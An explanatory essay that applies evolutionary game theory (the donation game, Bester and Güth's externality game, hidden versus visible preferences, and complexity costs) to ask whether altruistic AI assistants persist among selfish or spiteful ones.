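# The evolutionary stability of altruistic AI agents among selfish ones

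## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is altruistic, in the economist's sense, when its objective gives positive weight to what other parties earn as well as to what its own user earns. A type of agent is evolutionarily stable when, once it is common, a few newcomers of another type cannot spread at its expense. The question is whether altruistic agents last among selfish ones if people keep copying whichever agents earn most. Economists have asked the same question about human motives since the 1980s, and most of the tools for answering it come from that work.

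*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that raises the question. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that slows down for everyone when total use gets too high. An assistant can use the service as much as possible, which benefits its own user, or hold back so that the service stays fast. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a rule. They make decisions too quickly for users to approve each one, so users influence them through the general instruction they give at the start. Suppose that users compare results, and that those who do badly tend to switch to the setup of someone who does better. Assistants that hold back improve the service for all users, including those whose assistants take everything they can, so it is not obvious that anyone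 would keep choosing assistants that hold back.

### The donation game

The simplest model of this tension is the donation game, in which each of two players decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Game theorists call paying the cost cooperation and refusing to pay it defection. In *The Calculus of Selfishness*, Sigmund's (2010) textbook on the mathematics of cooperation, a donor pays one dollar for the other player to receive three, so b = 3 and c = 1. With these values, an agent's payoff is as follows.

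| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators each receive 3 and give up 1, for a net payoff of 2. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator ends at −1 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the other player does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. This ordering of payoffs makes the donation game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of conflict between individual and joint interest.

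A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium of the donation game is mutual defection, although both players would do better under mutual cooperation. If both cooperate, either one gains by defecting (3 instead of 2). If only one cooperates, that player gains by defecting (0 instead of −1). If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating does worse (−1 instead of 0).

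In a large, randomly matched population, a share x of the agents are unconditional altruists, which cooperate with every partner. The rest are selfish and always defect. Every agent has probability x of meeting an altruist and receiving 3, and altruists also lose 1 in every match by cooperating. Altruists therefore average 3x − 1 and selfish agents 3x. When nine agents in ten are altruists, altruists average 1.7 and selfish agents 2.7; when one in ten is, the averages are −0.7 and 0.3. The gap is always 1 because both kinds are equally likely to receive the benefit, but only altruists lose 1 by cooperating.

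In a small population the altruists do slightly worse still, because an altruist cannot be its own partner and so meets altruists a little less often than a selfish agent does. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* gives the gap as c + b/(N − 1) for a population of N agents, again whatever the mix. The gap is about 1.33 with ten agents and 1.03 with 101.

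How fast the altruists disappear depends on how payoffs affect the number of agents of each kind. Sigmund derives one standard rule from imitation: an agent occasionally compares itself with another chosen at random, and if the other earns more, it switches to the other's behaviour with a likelihood that grows with the difference. Under this rule the altruists' share of the population, x, changes at the rate −x(1 − x), because comparisons between the two kinds occur in proportion to x(1 − x) and only altruists switch. The ratio of altruists to selfish agents falls by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of the model's time, so a population that starts out 99 percent altruist is 1 percent altruist after a little more than nine units. Over the same period the average payoff, 2x, falls from nearly 2 to nearly 0, even though each agent that switches improves its own position.

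### What an agent earns and what it aims at

An agent's material payoff, which biologists call fitness, is what it actually earns in an interaction. Material payoffs determine which agents spread. An agent's subjective preferences are the objective it acts on, which can differ from its material payoff. For example, the two differ for an assistant instructed to consider other users.

Economists usually represent concern for others as a single number, the altruism weight α (alpha). The agent maximises its own material payoff plus α times the partner's. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews work that lets α take any value. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 1 values the partner's payoff as much as its own, and one with a negative α is spiteful, meaning it will accept a loss to make the partner lose too.

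In the donation game, cooperating takes 1 from the agent and adds 3 to its partner, so it changes the agent's objective by 3α − 1. An agent with α above 1/3 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. For example, an agent with α = 1/2 facing a selfish partner values cooperating at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and defecting at 0, so it cooperates. Its material payoff is still −1, and users compare setups by material payoff. When two agents with α = 1/2 meet, both cooperate, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium under their own objectives but not in material payoffs. An agent with α = 0.2 gives some weight to its partner's payoff but too little to cooperate, so in this game it behaves exactly like a selfish agent.

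Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, use a trust game to show how to keep the two accounts apart. An investor can either keep a modest sure payoff or trust a trustee, who can then take everything, for a payoff of 1, or reward the trust, for a smaller payoff r. The trustee may have a conscience, which subtracts m from its subjective valuation of taking everything. If m is larger than 1 − r, the trustee rewards the investor. After working out what every type of player does, Berninghaus and colleagues set m back to zero and count only the payoffs the players received. A conscience can therefore help or harm its owner only through its effects on behaviour, including the behaviour of others.

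### Invasion and evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. Imagine a population in which everyone uses some strategy x, and let a small share of newcomers use y. If the newcomers earn more on average than the residents, they spread, and y has invaded. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if the residents earn strictly more than the newcomers, whichever other strategy the newcomers use, provided there are few enough of them. Write w(x, y) for the payoff of an agent that uses x against a partner that uses y. Since nearly every match is with a resident, performance against residents decides the matter, and performance against newcomers only breaks ties. Alger states the test accordingly. Strategy x is stable against y if one of two conditions holds:

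- w(x, x) > w(y, x): residents do better against residents than newcomers do;
- w(x, x) = w(y, x) and w(x, y) > w(y, y): the two do equally well against residents, and residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

Cooperation is not evolutionarily stable in the donation game. Cooperators earn 2 from each other, but a defector earns 3 from them, so defectors invade. If one agent in a hundred defects, the defectors average 2.97 and the cooperators 1.97. Defection is stable by the first condition, because defectors earn 0 against each other and a cooperator among them earns −1.

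The tie-breaking condition matters when newcomers and residents do equally well against residents. Suppose a few agents recognise their own kind without error, cooperate only with them, and defect against everyone else. Against selfish residents they earn 0, the same as the residents earn against each other. With each other they earn 2, while a selfish agent that meets one of them earns 0. The second condition therefore fails, so a selfish population is not stable against these newcomers, though this argument depends on their recognition being error-free.

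Sometimes both comparisons are ties. An agent with α = 0.2 and one with α = 0 both defect in every donation game and earn the same payoffs, so neither can drive out the other. For this reason, Alger and Weibull (2018), in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, state many results as stability against "behaviorally distinct" types, which are types that would choose differently from residents when everyone else behaves as residents do.

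Whether a type is stable also depends on which rivals it is tested against. When types are strategies in a given game, the rivals are the strategies that the game allows. When types are preferences, there is no natural list of rivals, as Alger points out, so the researcher has to decide which ones to admit. A selfish type may be stable against every type with a fixed altruism weight but not against an agent whose objective takes some other form, as the newcomers with perfect recognition illustrate.

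### Letting preferences evolve

In the classic models, each agent carries a strategy, and selection acts on strategies directly. In the indirect evolutionary approach, selection acts instead on subjective preferences, which differ between agents. When two agents meet, each chooses what best serves its own preferences, given what it expects the other to do. Most models assume that the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. The choices produce material payoffs, and the preferences whose holders earn more become more common. Alger and Weibull note that computing payoffs at equilibrium is usually justified on the grounds that behaviour adapts much faster than preferences do, so play settles before the mix of preferences changes noticeably.

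Analyzing the evolution of preferences can give different results from analyzing the evolution of strategies, because agents with preferences respond to their partners. A resident with a fixed strategy acts the same way toward every partner, but a resident that chooses its action and knows something about its partner's preferences may treat a newcomer differently from a fellow resident. A newcomer's preferences can therefore change what it receives from others. The stability test has the same form, but its payoffs now come from the equilibrium of each pair.

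Making altruism visible does not help an agent with a plain altruism weight in the donation game. A selfish agent defects whatever it learns about its partner, so an agent with α = 1/2 still earns −1 against it. Visible altruism can benefit the altruist only in games where the partner's best choice depends on what the altruist will do. Economists have found that it may be evolutionarily stable in such games.

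The idea has roots in work on altruism by the economists Gary Becker and Jack Hirshleifer in the 1970s, and in Thomas Schelling's observation in 1960 that a player can gain by limiting its own choices. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked which tastes a person would want to have if tastes could help with commitment. In his example, blushing can expose a lie, but being known to blush helps in dealings that need trust. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalized the idea in 1992 by proposing to treat preferences as the outcome of evolution instead of taking them as given. According to Alger and Weibull, they illustrated this with a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity was stable.

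Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to retaliation, the urge to harm those who have done harm even when the damage is past repair, and allowed for both complete and incomplete information. The approach got its name from Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, who used it on a game of trust. They saw it as a way to combine the rational choice of economics with the norm-following of sociology, since people choose rationally in light of their preferences, and success or failure shapes those preferences. Berninghaus and colleagues later placed it between models in which players choose everything deliberately, even whether to have a conscience, and models in which selection determines everything and nobody chooses. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social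 Dilemmas* (2025) applies the approach to a wide class of social dilemmas and concludes that selection can favour caring about others, because an agent that values the game differently can change how its opponents play.

### Exploitation and extinction

Selfish agents can exploit altruists without driving them to extinction. Exploitation happens in a single match, where the altruist gives up 1, the partner gives up nothing, and they end at −1 and 3. A type goes extinct when its average score over all its matches stays below its rivals' average for long enough.

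Altruists can be exploited regularly and still spread. Suppose an altruist gives up 1 to give its partner 3, and matching is not random. Altruists meet other altruists in eight matches out of ten and are exploited in the other two, while selfish agents meet altruists in only two out of ten. Altruists then average 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and selfish agents average 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the altruists spread.

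A type can also die out without being exploited. Suppose an agent inspects every partner, losing 0.1 each time, and cooperates only with its own kind. Selfish agents gain nothing from it. But as long as fewer than one agent in twenty is of its kind, it gains less from cooperation than it loses to inspection, so it earns less than the 0 that selfish agents earn.

A type can decline even when its payoff is high. If nine in ten agents are unconditional altruists and matching is random, each altruist averages 1.7, far more than anyone earns in a population of selfish agents. The altruists' share still falls, because selfish agents in the same population average 2.7. A user who looked only at his own assistant's earnings would see no sign of this decline.

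*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which cooperative people are exploited for a time but do not die out. Some people are selfish, and others would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expected the same in return, but nobody can tell which is which. When too few people are cooperative, everyone defects. Both kinds then earn the same and their shares stay constant, so a cooperative preference that never leads to cooperation is not a disadvantage. Ao and Wu then let people act through an AI that cannot defect and that the other side can identify. If cooperative people are not too rare, they adopt the AI because it reassures others like them, and selfish people exploit those who adopt it. The cooperative share shrinks until using the AI is no longer worthwhile and adoption falls to zero. The exploitation then stops, and so does the selection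 against cooperative people, who remain in the population in smaller numbers.

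## How a visible concern for others can pay

Being visible does not help an altruist in the donation game, but it can help in interactions where one agent's choices affect what is best for the other. When two agents work on a joint project, each hour that one puts in may make the other's hours more productive. An agent that knows its partner will work hard then has a selfish reason to work harder itself. Bester and Güth (1998) found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that a moderate concern for the partner's payoff can be evolutionarily stable in a simple game of this kind, provided that the partner can see it.

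### The externality game

Two players choose their efforts, x and y, at the same time. The first player's material payoff is

x(ky + m − x)

and the second player's is y(kx + m − y). The positive number m is the basic return on a unit of effort, and x² is the cost of the effort. The number k measures how much the partner's effort changes the return on one's own. If k is positive, each player's effort helps the other, and if k is negative, it hurts the other. Economists call such side effects externalities, hence the name of the game.

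The formula also fits two competing firms, as 鵜野 explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of Bester and Güth's article. Let x and y be the firms' prices for two similar products that cost nothing to make. If the first firm sells m − x + ky units, its profit is the payoff above. A higher price at one firm sends customers to the other, so k is positive. If the firms choose quantities instead, a larger output by one lowers the price the other can charge, so k is negative.

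If the partner's effort is y, the best effort for a player with altruism weight α is

x = (m + k(1 + α)y)/2.

When k is positive, an altruist works harder than a selfish agent would in reply to the same y, because it also counts what its effort does for the partner. Both players know both weights, and each chooses its best effort given the other's. If the first player has weight α and the second has weight β, the first player's effort in the Nash equilibrium is

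x = m(2 + k(1 + α)) / (4 − k²(1 + α)(1 + β)).

Swapping α and β gives the second player's effort. With k = 1/2 and m = 1, the formula gives these efforts and payoffs (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Agent's weight | Partner's weight | Agent's effort | Partner's effort | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
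| 0 | 1/3 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.465 | 0.446 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.510 | 0.429 |

Bester and Güth prove that, for every nonzero k in the range they study, from −1 to 1, two altruists earn more than two selfish agents, but a selfish agent earns more than an altruist when the two are paired. Altruists can still resist invasion because a selfish newcomer has to outearn the residents, who mostly meet each other. Suppose nearly everyone has weight 1/3. A selfish newcomer earns 0.465 and its partner earns 0.446, but residents paired with each other earn 0.469, so the newcomer fails to invade.

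An altruist of weight 1/3 spreads in a selfish population. It earns 0.446 against a selfish partner, who earns 0.465, but two selfish agents who meet earn only 0.444 each. If these are the only two types, the altruist earns more than a selfish agent would against either kind of partner, so the selfish type dies out whatever the starting mix.

### Why the partner works harder

The altruist's advantage comes from its partner's response. A selfish agent that meets an altruist of weight 1/3 sees the altruist's preferences and expects it to put in more than the usual 0.667. Since k is positive, the altruist's extra effort raises the return on the selfish agent's own effort, so the selfish agent increases its effort to 0.682 out of self-interest. The altruist expects this and puts in 0.727.

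The altruist works more than is best for itself. If its partner's effort had stayed at 0.667, the altruist would have earned 0.441, which is 0.0037 less than a selfish agent earns. But the partner's extra effort adds 0.0055 to the altruist's payoff, so the altruist earns 0.0018 more than a selfish agent. The net effect depends on the altruist's weight, as these figures for an altruist among selfish agents show (own arithmetic, k = 1/2 and m = 1).

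| Altruist's weight | Altruist's effort | Selfish partner's effort | Loss from extra effort | Gain from partner's reply | Altruist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.4457 |
| 1/3 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.0037 | 0.0055 | 0.4463 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.0363 | 0.0204 | 0.4286 |

An altruist's loss is the square of its extra effort, while its gain grows roughly in proportion to that effort. A slightly altruistic agent therefore loses almost nothing and draws a noticeable response, but at weight 1 the loss exceeds the gain, and a lone altruist earns less than the selfish residents.

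A selfish newcomer among altruists faces the same effect in reverse. Residents of weight 1/3 put in an effort of 0.750 with each other, but when they see that a partner is selfish, they cut their effort to 0.727 because they expect less from the partner, not to punish it. If they had kept their effort at 0.750, the newcomer would have earned 0.473 and invaded. This is why hiding preferences changes the result, as the next section explains.

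### The stable weight

The weight that no newcomer can beat follows from the residents' replies. Suppose all residents have weight α. A newcomer's own weight matters only through the effort x that it ends up making, since the resident replies to that effort with (m + k(1 + α)x)/2. Each unit that the newcomer adds therefore brings k(1 + α)/2 more from the resident, and each unit from the resident is worth kx to the newcomer. The newcomer's material payoff is highest when

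ky + m − 2x + kx · k(1 + α)/2 = 0.

A resident with weight α chooses its effort so that

ky + m − 2x + αky = 0.

No newcomer can beat the residents if their effort satisfies both equations. Two residents make the same effort, so x = y, and the equations agree when α = k(1 + α)/2. Solving for α gives

α = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight on a partner's payoff equals the rate at which the partner's effort rises with the agent's own. A selfish agent in this game ignores that rate because it takes its partner's effort as given. An altruist with the stable weight ignores it too, but its concern for the partner leads it to the effort that a selfish agent would choose if it took the rate into account.

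The stable weight is 0.11 at k = 0.2, 1/3 at k = 1/2 and 0.82 at k = 0.9. Two stable altruists earn more than two selfish agents but less than the maximum joint payoff, which two agents of weight 1 reach. At k = 1/2, stable altruists earn 94 percent of that maximum and selfish agents earn 89 percent. At k = 0.9, the figures are 80 percent and 33 percent. As k approaches 1, so does the stable weight, but the stable altruists' share of the maximum falls towards 75 percent.

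Making preferences visible does not protect agents that value their partner's payoff as much as their own. When k = 1/2, residents of this kind (weight 1) earn 0.500 with each other. A visible selfish newcomer earns 0.510 and invades, even though its partner sees that it is selfish and cuts effort from 1.000 to 0.857. The most successful newcomer has a weight of about 0.45 and earns 0.521, because residents cut their effort less for it than for a selfish agent.

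Populations with an altruism weight between 1/3 and 1 can gradually become less altruistic. At weight 0.7, residents earn 0.491. A selfish newcomer earns 0.489 and fails to spread, but a newcomer of weight 0.6 earns 0.494 and spreads. Less altruistic newcomers can keep replacing residents until the weight reaches 1/3, where each agent earns 0.469. Testing altruistic agents only against selfish ones would miss this decline.

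### When spite pays

Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1, and for negative k they found selfishness stable. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, also allowed negative weights. With these, the formula k/(2 − k) holds for negative k too, and the stable agent there is spiteful. In the same year, Alex Possajennikov extended the result to values of k down to −2 and above 2.

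Spite can benefit AI assistants that share an online service. Suppose that effort is use of the service and that the value of each unit of use falls steadily as total use rises. With m = 1, an assistant that uses x while the other uses y gets a payoff of x(1 − x − y), which is the externality game with k = −1. The stable weight on the other's payoff is −1/3. These are the payoffs for the relevant pairs (own arithmetic).

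| Agent's weight | Partner's weight | Agent's use | Partner's use | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| −1/3 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| −1/3 | −1/3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

A spiteful assistant uses the service heavily, partly because this slows its partner down. A selfish partner that expects this cuts its own use, since the service will be slow. The spiteful assistant then earns 0.120, more than the 0.111 that selfish assistants earn with each other, so spite spreads. Once all assistants are spiteful, each earns 0.094, less than in the selfish population. Selfish assistants cannot return, because a selfish newcomer would earn only 0.090.

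Altruists do badly here even though every agent can see their preferences. Two assistants of weight 1 share the service perfectly, but a weight-1 assistant that meets a selfish one stops using the service. It cares only about the total payoff, which is highest when total use is 0.5, and the selfish assistant already uses that much. In this game, transparency lets selfish agents see which partners will cut back for them. The result would not hold for a service whose users have no reason to cut back when others use more.

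The stable weight is also negative when k is above 2. At k = 3, for example, it is −3, which is strong spite, even though each player's effort helps the other so much that they could earn as much as they liked by raising their efforts together. The equilibria behind this result are unstable. At k = 3 a selfish agent answers each extra unit of its partner's effort with 1.5 units of its own, so any departure from the equilibrium grows, and two agents of weight −3 overshoot even more. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* shows that at unstable equilibria, more concern for each other can lower both players' payoffs. If negative efforts are allowed, two selfish agents earn 1 each in equilibrium at k = 3, while two agents of weight 0.1 earn about 0.41 each. Agents that reach their choices by trial and error would not arrive at such equilibria, so this case has little bearing on them.

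### A general rule for biases

A stability test does not show whether a population that starts elsewhere will reach the stable type. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) answered this question in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* for a broad class of games in which two players choose actions on a scale, such as effort or price. Each agent has a bias, a number that measures how far its objective differs from its material payoff. An agent with a bias of 0 maximises its material payoff.

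Their main theorem requires that every pair of types has exactly one equilibrium, and that repeatedly eliminating any type that earns less than some other type against every remaining opponent leaves a single type. Under these conditions, if types that earn more always grow faster than types that earn less, the whole population converges to that single type from any starting mix that includes every type.

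In the externality game, the theorem covers weights from −1 to 1 and values of k between −2/5 and 1/2, apart from 0. For k = 0.4 (own arithmetic), the most profitable weight against partners with weights from −1 to 1 lies between 0 and 0.364, so an agent outside that range always does worse than one at its nearer end. Once agents outside the range have dwindled, the most profitable weight lies between 0.207 and 0.269, and one step later between 0.243 and 0.253. The ranges close in on k/(2 − k), which is 0.25. The earlier example uses k = 1/2, just outside the values the theorem covers, so only the stability result applies to it.

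Heifetz and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a bias. The direct effect is the loss from departing slightly from one's most profitable action, and for a small bias it is negligible. The indirect effect is the change in the opponent's action, which need not be negligible. Whether a positive or a negative bias helps depends on the answers to three questions:

- Does a higher action by the opponent help or hurt the agent?
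- Does the opponent raise or lower its action when the agent raises its own?
- Does a positive bias raise or lower the agent's own action?

For altruism the first and third answers always match, so whether it pays depends on the second. They match because an altruist raises its action when that helps the partner and lowers it when that hurts the partner, and in a symmetric game, if raising one player's action helps the other, the reverse is also true. Altruism pays if the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that more from one makes the other want to do more. Spite pays if they are strategic substitutes, meaning that more from one makes the other want to do less. According to 鵜野, Bester and Güth had already extended their own result to a general payoff function, finding that if weights cannot be negative, altruism can be stable only with complements and selfishness only with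 substitutes.

In the externality game, a positive k makes the actions both helpful and complementary, so the game does not show which property makes visible altruism benefit the altruist. Suppose instead that two agents correct errors in a shared database. Each agent's work helps both, but the work is a substitute because every error one fixes leaves less for the other to do. An altruist that does more therefore prompts its partner to do less, and the altruist loses. Now suppose two firms advertise against each other, and more advertising by one provokes more from the other. Advertising hurts the rival, but an altruist that holds back prompts its rival to hold back too, and the altruist gains. Knowing whether agents help each other is therefore not enough to tell whether visible altruism will last among them.

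Biases other than altruism can also raise an agent's payoff. Heifetz and colleagues apply their theorem to agents that misjudge m, the basic return on effort, and find that the population converges to moderate overconfidence whether k is positive or negative. Overconfident agents work harder. If the actions are complements, the partner also works harder, which helps because its effort is beneficial. If they are substitutes, the partner does less, which helps because its effort is harmful. With k = 1/2, the stable agent acts as if m were about 1.09 instead of 1, and two such agents earn 0.463 each. Heifetz and colleagues also find that the stable overconfidence shrinks as agents more often face situations in which nobody else's action depends on theirs, but disappears only when no strategic interaction is left.

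The companion paper *What to maximize if you must* (2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of bias benefits the agent and selection will not eliminate it. Selection therefore need not produce agents that simply maximise their own material payoffs, but the bias that survives may be spite or overconfidence rather than altruism.

### Agents that ignore their partners' preferences

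These results all depend on the partner adjusting to the preferences it sees. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) studied what happens when some agents do not adjust. They point out that a responsive agent can be at a disadvantage, as the selfish assistant was when it gave way to the spiteful one. An agent can avoid this by committing to a fixed action, whatever its partner wants.

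Their model therefore has two kinds of agent. A fixed-action agent always makes the same effort, which its partner knows. A responsive agent has an altruism weight, which its partner also knows. It plays its best reply against a fixed-action agent and the equilibrium against another responsive agent.

In such a population altruism is no longer the only stable outcome. Suppose again that k = 1/2 and m = 1, and that everyone is a responsive altruist of weight 1/3 (own arithmetic). If a newcomer always makes an effort of 0.75, a resident's best reply is also 0.75. Each earns 0.469, the same as when two residents or two newcomers meet. Selection therefore does not drive the newcomers out, and their number can grow by chance. Unlike the residents, however, the newcomers do not reduce their effort when they meet a selfish agent, and that agent earns 0.473 from them. Once newcomers make up about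 half the population, a few selfish agents can invade.

Newcomers also find it hard to earn more than a population that always makes the selfish effort of 0.667. An altruist of weight 1/3 works harder, but its partners do not adjust their effort, and it earns 0.441 compared with 0.444 for the rest of the population. Responsive selfish agents can enter without a disadvantage, since they also choose 0.667 and earn 0.444.

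Proposition 1 of DiGiovanni and colleagues covers a class of symmetric two-player games that includes the externality game. In these games, fixed-action agents that make the selfish effort are neutrally stable, meaning that no newcomer can outperform them but some can match them. Responsive agents are also neutrally stable if their weight is neutrally stable among responsive agents, as k/(2 − k) is in the externality game. No strategy in the combined set of fixed-action and responsive agents is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

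In Proposition 2, DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small amount from a responsive agent's payoff, because it has to work out a reply to each partner and a fixed-action agent doesn't. Where the two kinds of agent used to tie, the responsive agent now earns slightly less. In the example above, newcomers that always choose 0.75 therefore replace the altruists they imitate. Newcomers with a lower fixed effort can then replace them in turn, because only 0.667 is a best reply to itself. However small the penalty, the fixed selfish effort is the only stable strategy. This is a serious problem for the earlier theorems, which leave out fixed-action agents.

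### The cost of having a rule for every situation

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply to their own objection by looking at agents that play many different games. To do well in all of them, a fixed-action agent needs a separate action for each. A responsive agent can apply one altruism weight everywhere and work out its action in each game. They model this by penalizing a fixed-action agent for every distinct action it uses. A responsive agent receives the penalty once, for its weight, plus a small penalty for thinking.

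A fixed-action agent can still choose the effort with the highest payoff in each game, while a responsive agent must use one compromise weight for all of them. Which agent survives depends on whether this advantage outweighs the fixed-action agent's extra penalties. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this problem for pairs of externality games with m = 1 rather than solving it mathematically.

Each simulation began with ten agents, drawn at random from the responsive and fixed-action kinds, and ran for 30 rounds. In every round, each agent picked another at random and switched to the strategy that would earn the most against it, after costs. With a probability that fell from 1 percent in the first round to zero after round 20, the agent switched to a random strategy instead. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that this procedure fits agents that learn and revise their behaviour better than it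 fits genetic inheritance, so it is also closer to how users change their assistants' setups.

The penalty for thinking was 0.00001 in every experiment. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty per action in each experiment to roughly the smallest value at which the population almost always ended up responsive. The experiments therefore indicate which preferences evolve when the penalty per action is high enough, but not whether it usually is.

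In the first experiment, agents spent half their time in a game with almost no externality (k = 0.001) and half in a game whose k varied from −0.9 to 0.9. The charge was 0.001 per action. Altruism evolved when the second game's k was strongly positive, and spite evolved when it was strongly negative. Both grew stronger as k moved further from zero. When k was between −0.1 and 0.1, the surviving weight was close to zero. At k = −0.01, the two games were so alike that a single fixed action worked in both, and fixed-action agents took over.

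The second experiment varied how often agents played each game, with a charge of 0.002. When the two games had k = −1/2 and k = 1/2, altruism declined as the negative game became more common. It was still positive when agents played both games equally often, probably because payoffs are larger in the positive game, where selfish agents earn 0.444 each, compared with 0.160 in the negative one. In a mix of a strongly negative game (k = −0.75) and a weakly positive one (k = 0.05), spite evolved even when the negative game was rare, and it hardly changed once that game made up more than about a tenth of play. Reversing the signs of k produced altruism in the same way. A minority of interactions with strong effects can therefore determine the preferences that agents have in all their interactions.

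DiGiovanni and colleagues also measured the players' combined payoff in the games with k = 1/2 and k = −1/2 at charges from 0 to 0.002, averaging over ten runs. Without a charge, the population in most mixes settled on the selfish equilibrium, with close to the lowest combined payoff for that mix. At a charge of 0.0015, the population became responsive in every mix. This charge gave the highest combined payoff in mixes with up to 70 percent negative games. At 70 percent, however, the weight was only 0.0004 and payoffs hardly differed from those of selfish agents. At 90 percent, the combined payoff was close to its lowest because the agents had become spiteful. At charges between 0 and 0.0015, populations often cycled between responsive selfish agents and fixed-action agents that took advantage of them.

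The charge needed was smallest when one of the two games made up 90 percent of play. A fixed-action agent then gains little from having a second action, so a small charge is enough to deter it from adding one. The charge needed was largest when the games were about equally common.

A penalty of 0.0015 is 150 times the penalty for thinking, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic. They argue that an agent needs to acquire the ability to reason only once, and that the penalty for it should matter only when two strategies are otherwise equal, whereas an agent must repeatedly learn separate rules for different situations and recognise when each applies. This is plausible for animals with limited brains, but the model's conclusion depends on the ratio of the two penalties, and the model includes no estimate of either. DiGiovanni and colleagues also argue that complexity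 penalties keep out newcomers that secretly recognise each other, a threat that a later section examines.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the model may also apply to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Developers often penalise complex behaviour during such training, and some researchers argue that neural networks favour simple functions anyway. Agents trained together on a variety of tasks might therefore acquire a general concern for others, or a general spite, instead of a separate habit for each task. DiGiovanni and colleagues limit this prediction to tasks that satisfy the model's assumptions, including that every agent knows its partners' preferences.

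## What changes when preferences are hidden or partly visible

An altruist whose preferences are visible can do well in the externality game because its partner expects more effort from it and works harder in reply. A partner that knows nothing about those preferences has no reason to respond this way. Many interactions are like this. For example, an assistant dealing with a stranger's assistant may know nothing about the other's instructions.

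### Hidden preferences

Suppose again that k = 1/2 and m = 1, and that nearly everyone has an altruism weight of 1/3. Each agent knows how common each type is but learns nothing about its own partner. Residents therefore put in their usual effort of 0.750 even when they meet a selfish newcomer. The newcomer expects this and chooses 0.6875, the effort that maximizes its own payoff. It earns 0.473 to the residents' 0.469, so its type spreads.

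The newcomer's advantage over the residents is the square of the difference between their efforts, so here it is 0.0625², or about 0.004. Residents of weight 0.1 would be much closer to the best effort for themselves, so a hidden selfish newcomer would beat them by only 0.0003. Selection against hidden altruism therefore slows as altruism declines, but nothing offsets the altruists' loss. Altruists cannot return to a selfish population either, because a hidden altruist's extra effort draws no extra effort from its partners.

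The same reasoning applies to other games. When nobody can see preferences, a few newcomers do not change how residents act, so a newcomer's payoff against residents depends only on its own action. A selfish newcomer that predicts the residents correctly chooses the action with the highest material payoff, so it earns more than the residents if their actions are not best replies to each other in material payoffs. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, showed that when selection acts on the material payoffs of agents' actions, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed agents to have any preferences and reached the same conclusion for hidden preferences. They also showed that, when preferences are hidden, every strict Nash equilibrium,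 one in which a player who switches actions does strictly worse, is stable.

These results limit agents' actions rather than their preferences, so hidden altruism can survive where it leads to the same actions as selfishness. Suppose two cooperators earn 6 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If everyone is an altruist and cooperates, a selfish newcomer also cooperates, because cooperating earns it 6 and defecting would earn it 5. The newcomer earns the same as the altruists, so selection does not remove them.

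Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied which preferences survive when agents form subgroups to interact. They found that when preferences are hidden and the number of subgroups is large, selfish preferences are stable against small disturbances in essentially any standard environment, and stable from any starting mix in many of them. The number of subgroups matters because copying depends on relative payoffs. Suppose that a whole society consists of two selfish agents who play the externality game with k = 1/2 (own arithmetic). If one of them cuts its effort from 0.667 to 0.600, its payoff falls from 0.444 to 0.440, but its partner's falls to 0.422. The agent that cut its effort now earns more than its partner, so others would copy it. In a large society, the partner's loss hardly changes the average payoff, so the agent that cut its effort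 earns less than average.

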